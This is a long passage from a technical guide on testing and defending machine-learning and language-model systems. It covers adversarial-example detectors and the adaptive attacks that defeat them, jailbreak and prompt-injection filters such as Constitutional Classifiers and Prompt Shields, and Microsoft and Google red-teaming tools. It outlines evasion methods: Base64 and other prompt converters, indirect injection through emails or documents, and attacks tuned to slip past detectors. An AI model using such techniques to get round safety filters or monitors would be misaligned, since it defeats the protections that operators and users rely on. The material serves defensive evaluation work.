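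Changing one number in the image affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs. On average, that replaces about a third of one hash in the fingerprint (50 × 20 / 3,053), so the two fingerprints remain almost identical.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five black-box attacks that normally need thousands of queries. It detected most of them within two to six queries. The Boundary attack, a label-based search, took the longest to detect, at up to about 40 queries on average. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within the limit of 100,000 queries.

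The Blacklight paper favors rejecting queries over banning accounts. A banned attacker can continue from another account, and when the filter flags a harmless customer by mistake, rejection withholds one answer while a ban removes all access. But rejection works only if the filter catches nearly every query in an attack. Blacklight caught more than 90% of the queries in most attacks, but only 62% to 64% of the Boundary attack's queries on digits and road signs.

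Blacklight cannot detect an attack in which the attacker builds the image on a substitute model and sends it once. It may also flag harmless customers who send near-duplicates, such as consecutive frames from a security camera. Li and colleagues tried several attacks designed to avoid detection and found Blacklight robust against them. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, later adapted common attacks to four such defences, including Blacklight, and raised the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%.

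### Ten detectors under a stronger attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They attacked each in up to three ways: without knowledge of the detector, with knowledge of its design but not its parameters, and with full knowledge of it.

With full knowledge, an attacker can treat the classifier and detector as one larger classifier. For a detector that gives a positive score d to suspicious inputs, Carlini and Wagner added a class with the score

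(d + 1) × the classifier's highest score

If the classifier's highest score is 8 and d = 0.5, the added class scores 12, so the combined model labels the input as adversarial. If d = −0.5, the added class scores 4, so the combined model keeps the classifier's label. An ordinary attack therefore fools both the classifier and the detector if it makes the combined model choose a wrong class other than the added one.

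The table gives results for four of the ten. The last column shows the average ℓ2 size of the change an attacker needed, first without the detector and then with it:

| Detector | Images | Attacker unaware of the detector | Change needed with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse's added class | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |
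| Random switching-off of neurons | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Blurring | MNIST | 80% no longer misclassified | no increase |

The attack on Grosse's added class succeeded every time, with a change only 10% larger than an undefended model required. Keeping the defended model secret did not help much either. An attacker who trained a copy of it on different data succeeded 98% of the time, with a change 4% larger than for an undefended model. Grosse's batch test did not detect 100 adversarial digits or 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images, even though the attacker knew nothing about the test.

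The random method did best. It runs the network 30 times with different neurons switched off and flags inputs on which the predictions vary. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, with the detector catching 60% of the images. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly effective defence. They then searched for images that fooled many randomly altered networks at once, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, fooling the network and evading the detector took a change five times larger than fooling the network alone, but people still couldn't see it.

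One detector worked only because of a quirk in its test data. Its designers had noticed that certain statistical components of the image had unusual values in digits altered by an attack. Carlini and Wagner traced these components to the border of the MNIST images, where natural digits are almost always black. Ordinary attacks brighten those pixels slightly, but an attacker can leave them unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

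These results undermine Grosse's argument that adversarial inputs must look statistically unusual. Models also make mistakes on ordinary test images, which come from the same source as the training data, so a misclassified input isn't necessarily unusual. Carlini and Wagner conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from natural ones. Tramèr later proved that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, which suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to these ten designs.

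One recommendation is to report the share of attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%. On CIFAR-10, detectors that used an added class or a separate detection network had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks, which would make them useless in most products.

### Checking that an attack targets the detector

An evaluation can fail because its attack doesn't account for the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted their planted-input test to detect this problem. In the *regular test*, they modify the classifier so that each image has a nearby adversarial version that the detector accepts, and the attack has to find one. But if the detector rarely rejects anything on the modified task, an attack that doesn't account for it can still pass.

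The *inverted test* therefore reverses the detector's output. The planted inputs are now ones the detector flags, and the attack has to find an input that both fools the classifier and triggers the detector. An attack that accounts for the detector can do this as easily as it avoids detection, but one that doesn't will succeed only by luck. An adequate attack therefore has to pass both tests.

One published detector was reported to have 99% robust accuracy. The attack used to measure this found the planted input in 26% of cases in the regular test and 63% in the inverted test, below the 95% that Zimmermann and colleagues require. They then wrote an attack that fools the classifier while imitating the internal features of a clean image. The new attack scored 99% on the tests and reduced the detector's robust accuracy to below 12%.

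### Training the detector on attacks against it

Defenders have responded by applying adversarial training to the detector. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) leave the classifier unchanged and repeatedly train a separate detector on images that fool both networks. Accuracy on clean images then drops only when the detector raises a false alarm.

The first detectors, trained on ordinary PGD images, separated these from clean images perfectly but failed against an attack that also targeted the detector. At a 5% false-positive rate, that attack succeeded 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet, averaged over six detectors. After the new training, it succeeded about 1% of the time or less.

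There are good reasons to doubt the new figures. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10, yet one detector stopped all of them at a 5% false-positive rate. Its classifier is 93.0% accurate on clean images, so the pair handles at least 88% of images correctly. By Tramèr's theorem, the pair could be turned into a slow classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, whereas the best classifier on RobustBench scored 75.28% in July 2026.

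Lapid and colleagues report that attacks generally succeeded less often as the size limit increased, with success rates of up to 17% at some limits. This is a sign that gradient masking made the attack miss adversarial images that existed. The attack's progress also stalled after a few steps, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness, but masking would produce the same result. The regular and inverted tests would be a sensible next step.

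### Filters for language models

Language-model services combine several types of filter, often in the same product. A *prompt classifier* is usually a smaller language model trained on labelled attacks and harmless prompts. It returns a probability that a new prompt is hostile, which the service compares with a threshold. Azure's Prompt Shields, Google Cloud's Model Armor and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails can all screen prompts for attacks. Like Grosse's added class, a prompt classifier learns from the attacks its developers have collected and may miss new ones. It may also miss an attack in a long document if it reads only a limited amount of text at once, because an instruction split between two pieces may look harmless in each.

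*Text normalisation* converts disguised input into plain text before the filter checks it. It replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, deletes invisible characters and decodes formats such as Base64. The model should receive the same normalised text as the filter, or it will read text that the filter hasn't checked. Normalisation can also damage legitimate text, such as Persian, which uses an invisible character to separate parts of some words.

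Developers can also mark untrusted content to help the model tell data from instructions. In one version, the software replaces every space in a retrieved document with an unusual character, and the developer tells the model never to follow instructions in text marked this way. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) report in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that such marking reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2% on the GPT models they tested. Marking doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore injected text, because the model may not obey the developer's instruction.

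*Output checks* run after the model has answered. For a chatbot, the check is usually a second classifier that reads the response. For an agent, ordinary code can often do the checking. For example, an email assistant's software can refuse to send a message to any address the user has not approved. Injected text cannot change that rule, however it is worded, but the attacker may look for a route the rule doesn't cover, such as a web request that carries the same data.

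In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented filter for a commercial chatbot is Anthropic's. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its main aim is to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions, especially about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it in four steps:

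1. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden types of content. It allows questions about household chemicals, for instance, but not about making nerve agents.
2. A language model wrote many example prompts and responses for each type.
3. Software translated these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Anthropic trained one classifier on the prompts and another on the responses, and added harmless examples to reduce false alarms.

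The output classifier scores the response as the model writes it, so the service can stop the response partway. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the constitution and generate new training data.

Anthropic tested the system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in that sample. The classifiers also raised compute costs by 23.7%.

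Those 10,000 prompts were a fixed set, so a public challenge in February 2025 gives better evidence of how the system resists people who adapt to it. Over about a week, 339 participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Four people got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an earlier version, 183 people found no universal jailbreak, but that version refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

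*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which makes three changes. First, an *exchange classifier* reads the response together with the conversation, because an answer can look harmless without the question. Second, a classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Third, the initial screening uses *linear probes*, which calculate a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The model has already computed these activations to write its answer, so the probes add almost no computation.

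Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic at 0.05%. That rate means about 500 refusals per million harmless requests, compared with about 3,800 extra refusals for the first version. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours of red teaming and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic has not given a figure for the share of attacks blocked that can be compared directly with the first version's 95%.

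Anthropic ran or organised all these tests, but it paid outsiders to break the system and reported their successes. The results cover a narrow range of forbidden subjects, which makes the filter's task easier. They don't show that a similar filter would stop prompt injections, where the hostile instruction may be an ordinary request to forward an email. Linear probes need access to the model's internals, so customers who rent a model through a cloud service usually can't add them.

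### Thresholds when attacks are rare

If 0.1% of a million requests are adversarial, a filter that detects 95% of them and has a 1% false positive rate will raise 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about 9% of its alarms will be correct.

The same filter would look far better in a typical experiment. If half the test inputs were attacks, 99% of the inputs it flagged would be attacks. A buyer therefore needs separate figures for the detection rate and the false positive rate, and an estimate of how common attacks are in their own traffic.

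Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The first row of this table is the filter above, and the other two show what stricter thresholds might do:

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 83% |

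The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Automatic blocking at the first setting refuses about 10.5 harmless requests for each attack it stops. This is justified only if a successful attack does more than about 10.5 times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, which is clearly true of requests about nerve agents but probably not of requests for rude jokes.

Logging doesn't inconvenience users, so it can use a low threshold, but it doesn't prevent the harm. Staff time limits human review. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 365 hours per million requests at the first setting and about 60 at the second. Review also comes too late for a chatbot that answers within seconds, unless the service holds the response back. It suits slower decisions better, such as a large payment or the suspension of an account.

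A service can use several thresholds. It might block requests with very high scores, send those with the next-highest scores to a slower classifier or a person, and only log the rest. If a second filter kept 95% of the true alarms in the example and only 5% of the false ones, about 900 true and 500 false alarms would remain, so 64% of the remaining alarms would be true. The real gain would probably be smaller, because filters trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

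*Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019) shows that acting on every alarm can make a good classifier worse. In its mathematical example, a classifier is right 93% of the time. A detector designed for conditions in which half of all inputs fool the classifier is then added, and each alarm reverses the classifier's decision. Under normal conditions, accuracy falls to 79%, because the classifier was right about most of the inputs that trigger the detector. The paper recommends responding to *campaigns*, periods in which many hostile inputs arrive, instead of trying to catch each isolated input.

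A service can apply the same idea to individual accounts. If a harmless customer sends 20 requests and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more alarms is about 0.1%. An attacker whose attempts each have a 95% chance of detection will almost certainly reach three. Real false alarms may not be independent, since a chemistry teacher may trigger the same one repeatedly, so a person should review the account before anyone suspends it. Counting alarms also does not stop an attacker who succeeds on the first try or spreads the attempts over many accounts.

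## Azure's tools as Microsoft documents them

Microsoft's documentation describes what its testing tools and filters do, but not how well they work. Three of the tools are for language models and agents. PyRIT is an open-source library for attacking them. The AI Red Teaming Agent is a managed service built on PyRIT and is part of Microsoft Foundry, Azure's platform for building applications and agents with language models. Prompt Shields is a filter against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For classifiers and tabular models, Microsoft has two older tools, Counterfit and the error analysis in Azure Machine Learning.

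### PyRIT and the service built on it

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) divides the attacker-target-judge loop into parts that a tester can replace separately:

- *Datasets* hold the seed prompts or objectives.
- *Converters* change the form of a prompt, for example by translating it or writing it in Base64. A tester can apply several in a row.
- *Attack strategies* decide what to send next. The simplest sends each prompt once, while a multi-turn strategy writes each message in response to the target's last answer.
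- *Targets* are the systems under test, such as a model or a complete chatbot.
- *Scorers* label the responses, using a text search, a classifier or a judge model.

To test the pharmacy chatbot, a tester could fill the dataset with 50 questions about children's doses, add typos with a converter, and use a judge model as the scorer, with the pharmacy's dosing policy in its instructions. The tester has to write Python code to connect these parts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists multi-turn attacks, scoring and logging among PyRIT's strengths, and tracking an agent's state among its weaknesses.

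The AI Red Teaming Agent automates most of this work. The "agent" in its name is the tester, though the system it tests may also be an agent. Microsoft supplies the seed prompts, the evaluators and a language model trained to attack, and the developer chooses the target, the risks and the attack strategies. According to Microsoft's developer blog, the attacking model stays inside a Foundry project so that nobody can use it for other purposes.

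"Attack strategy" has a broader meaning in Foundry than in PyRIT. Most of the 24 strategies in Microsoft's main guide to the service are converters that rewrite the text in a fixed way, such as reversing the characters or adding accents. Only a few, such as Crescendo, build on the target's answers. A scan that uses only fixed converters therefore searches less effectively than the full loop, in which the attacker adjusts after each failed attempt.

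### One scan from seed prompts to scorecard

Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* sets out the simplest kind of run, which a developer starts from their own computer:

1. The developer names a target. It can be an Azure model, a PyRIT target or a *callback*, a short function that passes a prompt to any application and returns the answer.
2. The service supplies ten seed prompts for each of four risks (violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm), or 40 in total. The developer can ask for up to 100 per risk.
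3. The software sends the 40 prompts unchanged, to give a baseline.
4. It applies each chosen strategy to all 40 prompts and sends the results. The default groups add five strategies, so the target receives 40 × 6 = 240 prompts.
5. An evaluator rates how severe each response is and records whether the attack succeeded.
6. The software writes a scorecard with the ASR for each risk, each strategy and each combination of the two.

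The results might look like this:

| Strategy | Successes out of 40 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1 | 2.5% |
| Base64 | 8 | 20% |
| Reversed characters | 2 | 5% |
| Morse code | 0 | 0% |
| Past tense | 3 | 7.5% |
| Past tense, then Base64 | 6 | 15% |

The overall ASR is 20 out of 240, or 8.3%, which hides the weakness to Base64. If the developer added ten strategies that never succeeded, the overall ASR would fall to 3.1% without any change to the chatbot. The developer can therefore compare two versions of a product only by testing both with the same strategies, and the ASR for each strategy is more useful than the overall figure.

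Microsoft also groups strategies as easy, moderate or difficult, based on the attacker's effort rather than the chance of success. Base64 counts as easy because it needs only a simple program, while changing the tense counts as moderate because it needs another language model.

Ten prompts per risk are too few to rule out a serious weakness. Even if all ten attacks fail, the true attack success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

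The documentation includes a sample result that shows why people should read the responses. The prompt, written in Base64, requested a particular file's information on a violent subject. The target replied, also in Base64, that it couldn't open the file. The evaluator detected a refusal and recorded a failed attack. That label is correct, but the model had decoded the request and declined only because it lacked access to the file. The result doesn't show that the model would refuse a harmful request it could carry out.

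Developers can supply their own seed prompts, but Microsoft's instructions for local runs require each prompt to belong to one of the same four risks, because Microsoft's evaluators score the responses. The pharmacy's most important failure, a wrong dose for a child, fits none of these risks, so the pharmacy would have to use PyRIT with its own scorer, or another evaluation tool that lets it define the failure.

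### Which risks apply to models and which to agents

The main guide lists ten risk categories for the newer Foundry portal:

| Risk | What it can test | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful or unfair, sexual, violent and self-harm content | Models and agents | Locally or in the cloud |
| Copyrighted material, such as song lyrics | Models and agents | Locally or in the cloud |
| Computer code with security flaws | Models and agents | Locally or in the cloud |
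| Unfounded claims about a person's traits or emotions | Models and agents | Locally or in the cloud |
| Prohibited actions | Agents only | Cloud only |
| Sensitive data leakage | Agents only | Cloud only |
| Task adherence | Agents only | Cloud only |

In June 2026, Microsoft's guide for the older "classic" portal listed only the four kinds of harmful content. A team following that guide could easily conclude that the service can't test agents.

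The agent tests run only in the cloud because Microsoft provides a partly isolated environment there. A local scan can send prompts to an agent through a callback, but it examines only the agent's text reply. The callback also makes it possible to test applications outside Azure. In a 2025 talk, according to AI Engineer's notes, a Microsoft presenter attacks a document-search application that runs on a local model.

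### How the agent tests work

Microsoft (2025) introduced the agent tests and explained how each one works.

To test for *sensitive data leakage*, Microsoft fills simulated versions of Azure tools, such as a database or a password store, with invented personal, financial and medical data. The attacker asks for the data directly or under a pretext, such as needing sample account numbers for a compliance check. Software then searches the agent's output for text formatted like sensitive data.

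This check is quick and consistent, but it counts an account number the agent made up as a leak. It would probably miss a leak in ordinary words, such as an answer revealing that a named customer takes insulin. The test doesn't cover data the agent retains from earlier conversations or data its model learned in training.

*Prohibited actions* tests whether the agent does something the company has ruled out. Foundry drafts a list of such actions from the agent's tools and their descriptions. The list separates actions the agent must never take (such as social scoring), high-risk actions that need a person's approval (such as payments), and irreversible actions that need disclosure and confirmation (such as deleting files). A person must review the list before the run. Foundry then writes attacks based on the list, and the evaluator checks the agent's answers and tool calls against it.

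The list determines both the attacks and the verdicts, so the review is important. If a pharmacy's agent can change a delivery address and nobody puts that on the list, the software may never try it and the evaluator may not count it. Microsoft describes its default list as illustrative and warns that using it does not guarantee legal compliance.

*Task adherence* is a pass-or-fail test of whether the agent achieved the user's goal, obeyed its rules and followed the required procedure. An agent that issues a correct refund without checking the order number would fail on procedure. The test mixes ordinary and adversarial cases, so a failure may mean that the agent is unreliable rather than easy to attack. A team should record results for the two kinds separately where it can.

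*Indirect injection* is an attack strategy in Foundry, not a separate risk. Microsoft pairs harmless user requests with emails or documents that contain a placeholder. During the run, the software replaces the placeholder with an attack suited to the chosen risk, and a mock tool returns the email or document to the agent. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that make the agent leak data, take a prohibited action or depart from its task.

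The mock tools can supply invented data but can't yet imitate a tool's effects, such as sending a message or changing a record. Microsoft's test may therefore miss a failure that develops over several actions, each depending on the result of the last. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, let agents run real commands in a container and then checked the container for damage.

### Limits that Microsoft states

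All the tests use only text, so they can't show whether an attacker could hide instructions in an image. Microsoft also describes the leakage and prohibited-actions tests as single-turn and English-only.

Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* includes sample code that tests for prohibited actions with the number of turns set to five, which is inconsistent with the stated limit. The limit may be out of date, or the setting may not affect every test. A tester can check by counting the turns in the output.

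The biggest gap may be in the agents and tools the service can test. According to the December 2025 version of the main guide, it supports agents hosted on Foundry that developers define with a prompt or package as a container, but not Foundry's workflow agents or any agents hosted elsewhere. Under the same guide, it supports calls to Azure's own tools, but not function calls (the usual way for an agent to use a company's own code), browser automation, control of a computer's screen, or calls to other agents. The cloud instructions from May 2026 still list only prompt and container agents.

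A team with a browsing agent, for example, needs a different test, perhaps one it builds with PyRIT.

Microsoft warns that its invented data does not represent real data, and that its runs contain only adversarial inputs. The ASR therefore doesn't measure wrongful refusals, and a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the content tests. To measure wrongful refusals, a team would also need to run harmless requests. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a leaderboard that uses a list of risks from NVIDIA and Microsoft, tests both kinds of request, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

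Language models judge whether many of the attacks succeeded, so a second run may give a different attack success rate (ASR). Microsoft warns about false positives and recommends that people review results before acting on them. Reviewers should also check some of the attacks marked as failed, since the models miss harmful responses too.

Microsoft advises teams to test agents in a "purple environment", which has production-like resources but is separate from production. The service limits how aggressive its attacks are because it lacks a fully locked-down sandbox. A successful attack could still make an agent with real tools send an email or delete a file.

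### Release status and price in December 2026

Microsoft has not made the service's release status clear. It launched the AI Red Teaming Agent as a public preview in April 2025 and added the agent tests, also in preview, that November. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud (preview) (classic)* still had a preview notice in May 2026, but the instructions for the newer portal did not. A July report from a news aggregator, The AI Wire's *Microsoft makes Foundry Local generally available, extends AI Red Teaming Agent* (2026), describes a new scan for models on users' own devices as a public preview.

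The announcements at Ignite, Microsoft's November 2026 conference, don't make clear whether the red-teaming service has left preview. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) lists the AI Red Teaming Agent in a product group called Foundry Safety but gives no release status. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) reports that rubric evaluators, which score outputs against written criteria, are in preview and that multi-turn evaluation is generally available. Multi-turn evaluation is a separate feature from the red-teaming service.

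A company should treat the service as a preview unless Microsoft confirms otherwise. Microsoft advises against using previews for production workloads. The lack of a service guarantee matters less for a testing tool than for a filter, because an outage of the testing tool would delay a release but not expose users to attacks.

At launch, Microsoft billed scans by how much they used its safety evaluations (*Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent*, 2025), though prices may have changed since. A team can control the cost mainly through the number of prompts. The default scan evaluates 40 responses, while 100 prompts per risk with all five default strategies produce 2,400. The target's own model calls usually cost extra.

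### Prompt Shields and Foundry's guardrails

Prompt Shields checks the user's prompt and any documents that the application is about to give the model, and reports whether it detected an attack in each. For example, if an email assistant submits a user's request and an email, and the service flags only the email, the email probably contains an injection and the assistant can leave it out. Developers can call the service directly or switch it on for a model in Foundry. The service limits how much text it accepts per call, so applications have to split long documents.

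Prompt Shields gives a yes-or-no answer. The developer can choose whether to block a flagged input or only record it, but can't set a stricter or looser threshold. Foundry's filters for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content do allow this, because they rate severity and let the developer choose the level at which to block. A team whose customers trigger too many false alarms in Prompt Shields could record flagged inputs and use a second check to decide which to block.

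In Foundry, these checks form part of a *guardrail*, a named set of controls. Each control combines a risk to detect, a point to check and an action to take (大魔術熊貓工程師, 2026, *Day 22｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰*). The four possible points are the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. To protect an email assistant, a developer would check the user's input for jailbreaks and the tool's response for indirect injections.

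The same post, a practitioner's guide in Chinese, gives an example of a request such a filter can't catch. Alice asks an agent to approve Bob's expenses, though she has no authority to approve them. Her message contains nothing harmful for the filter to block, so the application's own code has to check her permissions. The post also warns that developers can't assume a guardrail checks tools it doesn't support. Its examples use simulated alarms, so they explain the design but don't test the live filter.

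Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026) describes another Microsoft control, a preview feature that detects and blocks sensitive data in prompts before an agent processes them. According to Brady, guardrails with custom rules are in private preview, so most customers can't use them yet.

Administrators can use Azure Policy, Azure's system for enforcing company-wide settings, to require protection against jailbreaks and indirect attacks. Foundry's new compliance view shows which agents and models break the rules. This can confirm that a filter is on, but not that it stops attacks. To measure that, a team can run the same scan with the guardrail on and off. If the ASR is 12% without it and 3% with it, the guardrail stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This result may overstate the filter's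 effectiveness, because Microsoft supplies both the filter and the seed prompts and may have trained the filter on similar prompts. The team should add attacks from another source, such as garak.

### Classifiers and tabular models

Counterfit is a command-line tool that Microsoft released in 2021 for attacking conventional machine-learning models. It provides a common interface for running attacks from other libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and TextAttack. The tester writes a short piece of code that sends an input to the model and returns the model's scores, then chooses an attack and runs it. This suits black-box testing of a fraud-detection or image model reached through a web address.

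When Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, it described Counterfit as still useful for traditional models but unsuitable for generative ones. Counterfit's development appears to have largely stopped since then. A new project would probably do better to use ART directly, with the precautions that ART's security flaw requires. A team that already relies on Counterfit should run it on an isolated machine, because it depends on old versions of other packages.

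Error analysis in Azure Machine Learning looks for groups of inputs on which the model makes unusually many mistakes. It doesn't attack the model. The developer supplies a test set with correct answers, and the software trains a decision tree to separate the rows the model got wrong from the ones it got right. Each branch describes a group by its features, such as borrowers who rent and earn less than a certain amount.

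The tool reports an *error rate* and an *error coverage* for each group. Suppose a loan model gets 800 of 10,000 rows wrong, and 400 of those errors fall in a group of 1,000 low-income renters. The group's error rate is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, compared with 8% overall. Its error coverage is 400 out of 800, or 50%, so fixing this group would remove up to half the errors. A tiny group can have a high error rate but low coverage, in which case fixing it would barely change the total number of errors.

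An adversarial tester can use the result to decide where to search first. The tester can also attack the rows with another tool, then load the valid altered rows into the error analysis to see which borrowers' predictions are easiest to change. Error analysis covers only the inputs it is given, so a low error rate in every group doesn't show that the model resists attack.

Error analysis is part of Azure Machine Learning's Responsible AI dashboard, and its code is open source. Microsoft's recent work on adversarial testing has focused on language models and agents in Foundry, so a team should check that the dashboard's packages still support its versions of Python and scikit-learn before relying on them.

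### A scheduled test in a release pipeline

Microsoft provides RAMPART, a tool for running safety tests in a release pipeline, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development* (2026) reports. A release pipeline is the series of automatic checks that software must pass before customers receive it. RAMPART builds on PyRIT and works with Pytest, a common framework for testing Python code. Microsoft intends PyRIT for security researchers who search a finished system for new failures, and RAMPART for engineers who test a system as they build it.

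RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a pass rule, such as Microsoft's example that an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs. With ten runs, an agent that is safe 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing. With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 8%. The 80% rule is also far too lenient for serious harm, since attackers can retry.

A team could combine RAMPART with the managed service as follows:

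1. After every code change, RAMPART repeats attacks that have worked before, to check that the repairs still hold.
2. Before each release, the pipeline installs the new version in a non-production environment and starts a larger scan. The team keeps the seed prompts, strategies and evaluator version the same each time.
3. The pipeline checks the scan's status every few seconds until it ends.
4. It compares the results with the thresholds and blocks the release if they are too high.
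5. A person reviews the successful attacks and a sample of the failed ones.
6. After the release, the service repeats the scan on a schedule, such as once a week.

In the third step, Microsoft's sample code waits until a scan is completed, failed or canceled, then fetches the results in every case. A pipeline that copied this code might find no successful attacks in a failed scan and approve the release. It should count the test as failed unless the scan completed and returned the expected number of results.

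The team should also test the evaluator. Microsoft's sample callback returns the same polite refusal to every prompt, so its ASR should be 0%. A second callback that always returns a saved harmful response should score close to 100% on the matching risk. If either result is wrong, the ASR for the real chatbot is unreliable.

Thresholds should depend on the harm. If an attack makes the chatbot issue a payment without approval, one confirmed success should block the release. For offensive language, the team might send 400 unaltered prompts, 100 for each of the four content risks, and block the release if more than eight succeed. If the attacks are independent and the evaluator makes no mistakes, a chatbot with a true ASR of 1% would fail this test about 2% of the time, and one with a true ASR of 4% would pass about 2% of the time. With only 40 prompts, the team couldn't reliably distinguish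 the two chatbots.

Developers may have trouble reproducing failures found by cloud scans. Microsoft removes the harmful inputs from cloud results so that staff don't have to see them, but these include the prompts an engineer would want to add to RAMPART. For content risks, the engineer can repeat the test locally, because the local scan's file contains the full conversations. The agent tests have no local version, so the team may have to write a similar attack itself.

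## Google Cloud's tools as Google documents them

Google Cloud has an evaluation service that a team can adapt for adversarial testing, and a filter called Model Armor. It has no documented equivalent of Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent. Many tutorials for Google's tools use outdated names because Google renamed its AI platform in 2026.

### From Vertex AI to Agent Platform

Vertex AI was Google Cloud's platform for training and running machine-learning models. It became part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April 2026. Gerstenhaber and Bachman (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, announced that Google would deliver all Vertex AI services only through the new platform from then on. These are the name changes that matter most for testing, from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026):

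| Name before April 2026 | Current name |
|---|---|
| Gen AI evaluation service on Vertex AI | Gen AI evals |
| Vertex AI Agent Engine | Agent Runtime |
| Vertex AI Model Monitoring | Model Monitoring on Agent Platform |
| Vertex AI Serverless Training | Agent Platform Serverless Training |
| Vertex AI Pipelines | Agent Platform Pipelines |

In September 2026, Google moved the agent features of its Python library into a new package and warned that the change could break existing programs.

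### The evaluation service

The service runs an agent on a set of test cases and scores the *trace* of each conversation, which is the record of its messages and tool calls. Google describes the service as generally available. Agentpedia, a secondary source, dates general availability to 31 July 2026 and reports that the Python client was still in preview.

A *case generator* reads the agent's instructions and tool descriptions and writes test cases. According to Google Cloud's *Simulate agent behavior*, each case has a starting prompt and a conversation plan. The plan is a hidden instruction that sets the simulated user's goals and its reactions to the agent's questions. Developers can steer the generator with a sentence or two, edit its cases, and add their own.

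A language model called the *user simulator* then writes each of the user's messages, based on the plan and the conversation so far. An *environment simulator* intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns whatever the developer has chosen, such as invented data, an error or a delayed answer.

The service has more than 20 ready-made metrics. Some use a *rubric*, a list of pass-or-fail questions that a judge model answers about the trace. In the adaptive version, a model writes a new rubric for each case. If a customer asks a pharmacy's agent to reschedule a delivery, the questions might include whether the agent changed the right order and whether it confirmed the new date.

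The Safety metric checks responses for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content, sexually explicit material and personal information, and returns the policies they violate. This makes it useful for detecting jailbreaks but much less useful for detecting prompt injections. If injected text made an email assistant forward a confidential price list to a competitor, the assistant's reply might violate none of these policies. Teams can write their own metrics as Python functions or as instructions to a judge model.

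After a large run, the service can group failures by cause. It uses the team's list of causes or one that Google supplies for adaptive rubrics. If 60 conversations fail, the team might find that 45 have the same cause and fix that first.

The same metrics can run on live traffic. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a monitor that runs about every ten minutes, scores a sample of recent traces and records the results. It can send an alert when scores fall, but it can't stop an attack because it runs after the agent has acted. It can also miss attacks because it scores only a sample. If the monitor scores 5% of traffic, it has a 5% chance of scoring a given attack, and a 64% chance of scoring at least one of 20 attacks from the same person.

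### Building an adversarial test from these parts

Suppose the pharmacy's agent answers questions about medicines and can change delivery addresses. A team could test it as follows:

1. The team defines failure. It writes a Python function that fails any conversation in which the agent changes an address without the customer's confirmation code. For wrong doses, it gives a judge model the pharmacy's dosing policy.
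2. It asks the case generator for customers who want a child's dose that the label doesn't support. It removes duplicates and adds hostile cases by hand, including attacks that have worked before.
3. It writes one or more hostile personas for the user simulator.
4. To test for indirect injection, it uses the environment simulator to return a delivery note that contains an instruction to change the address.
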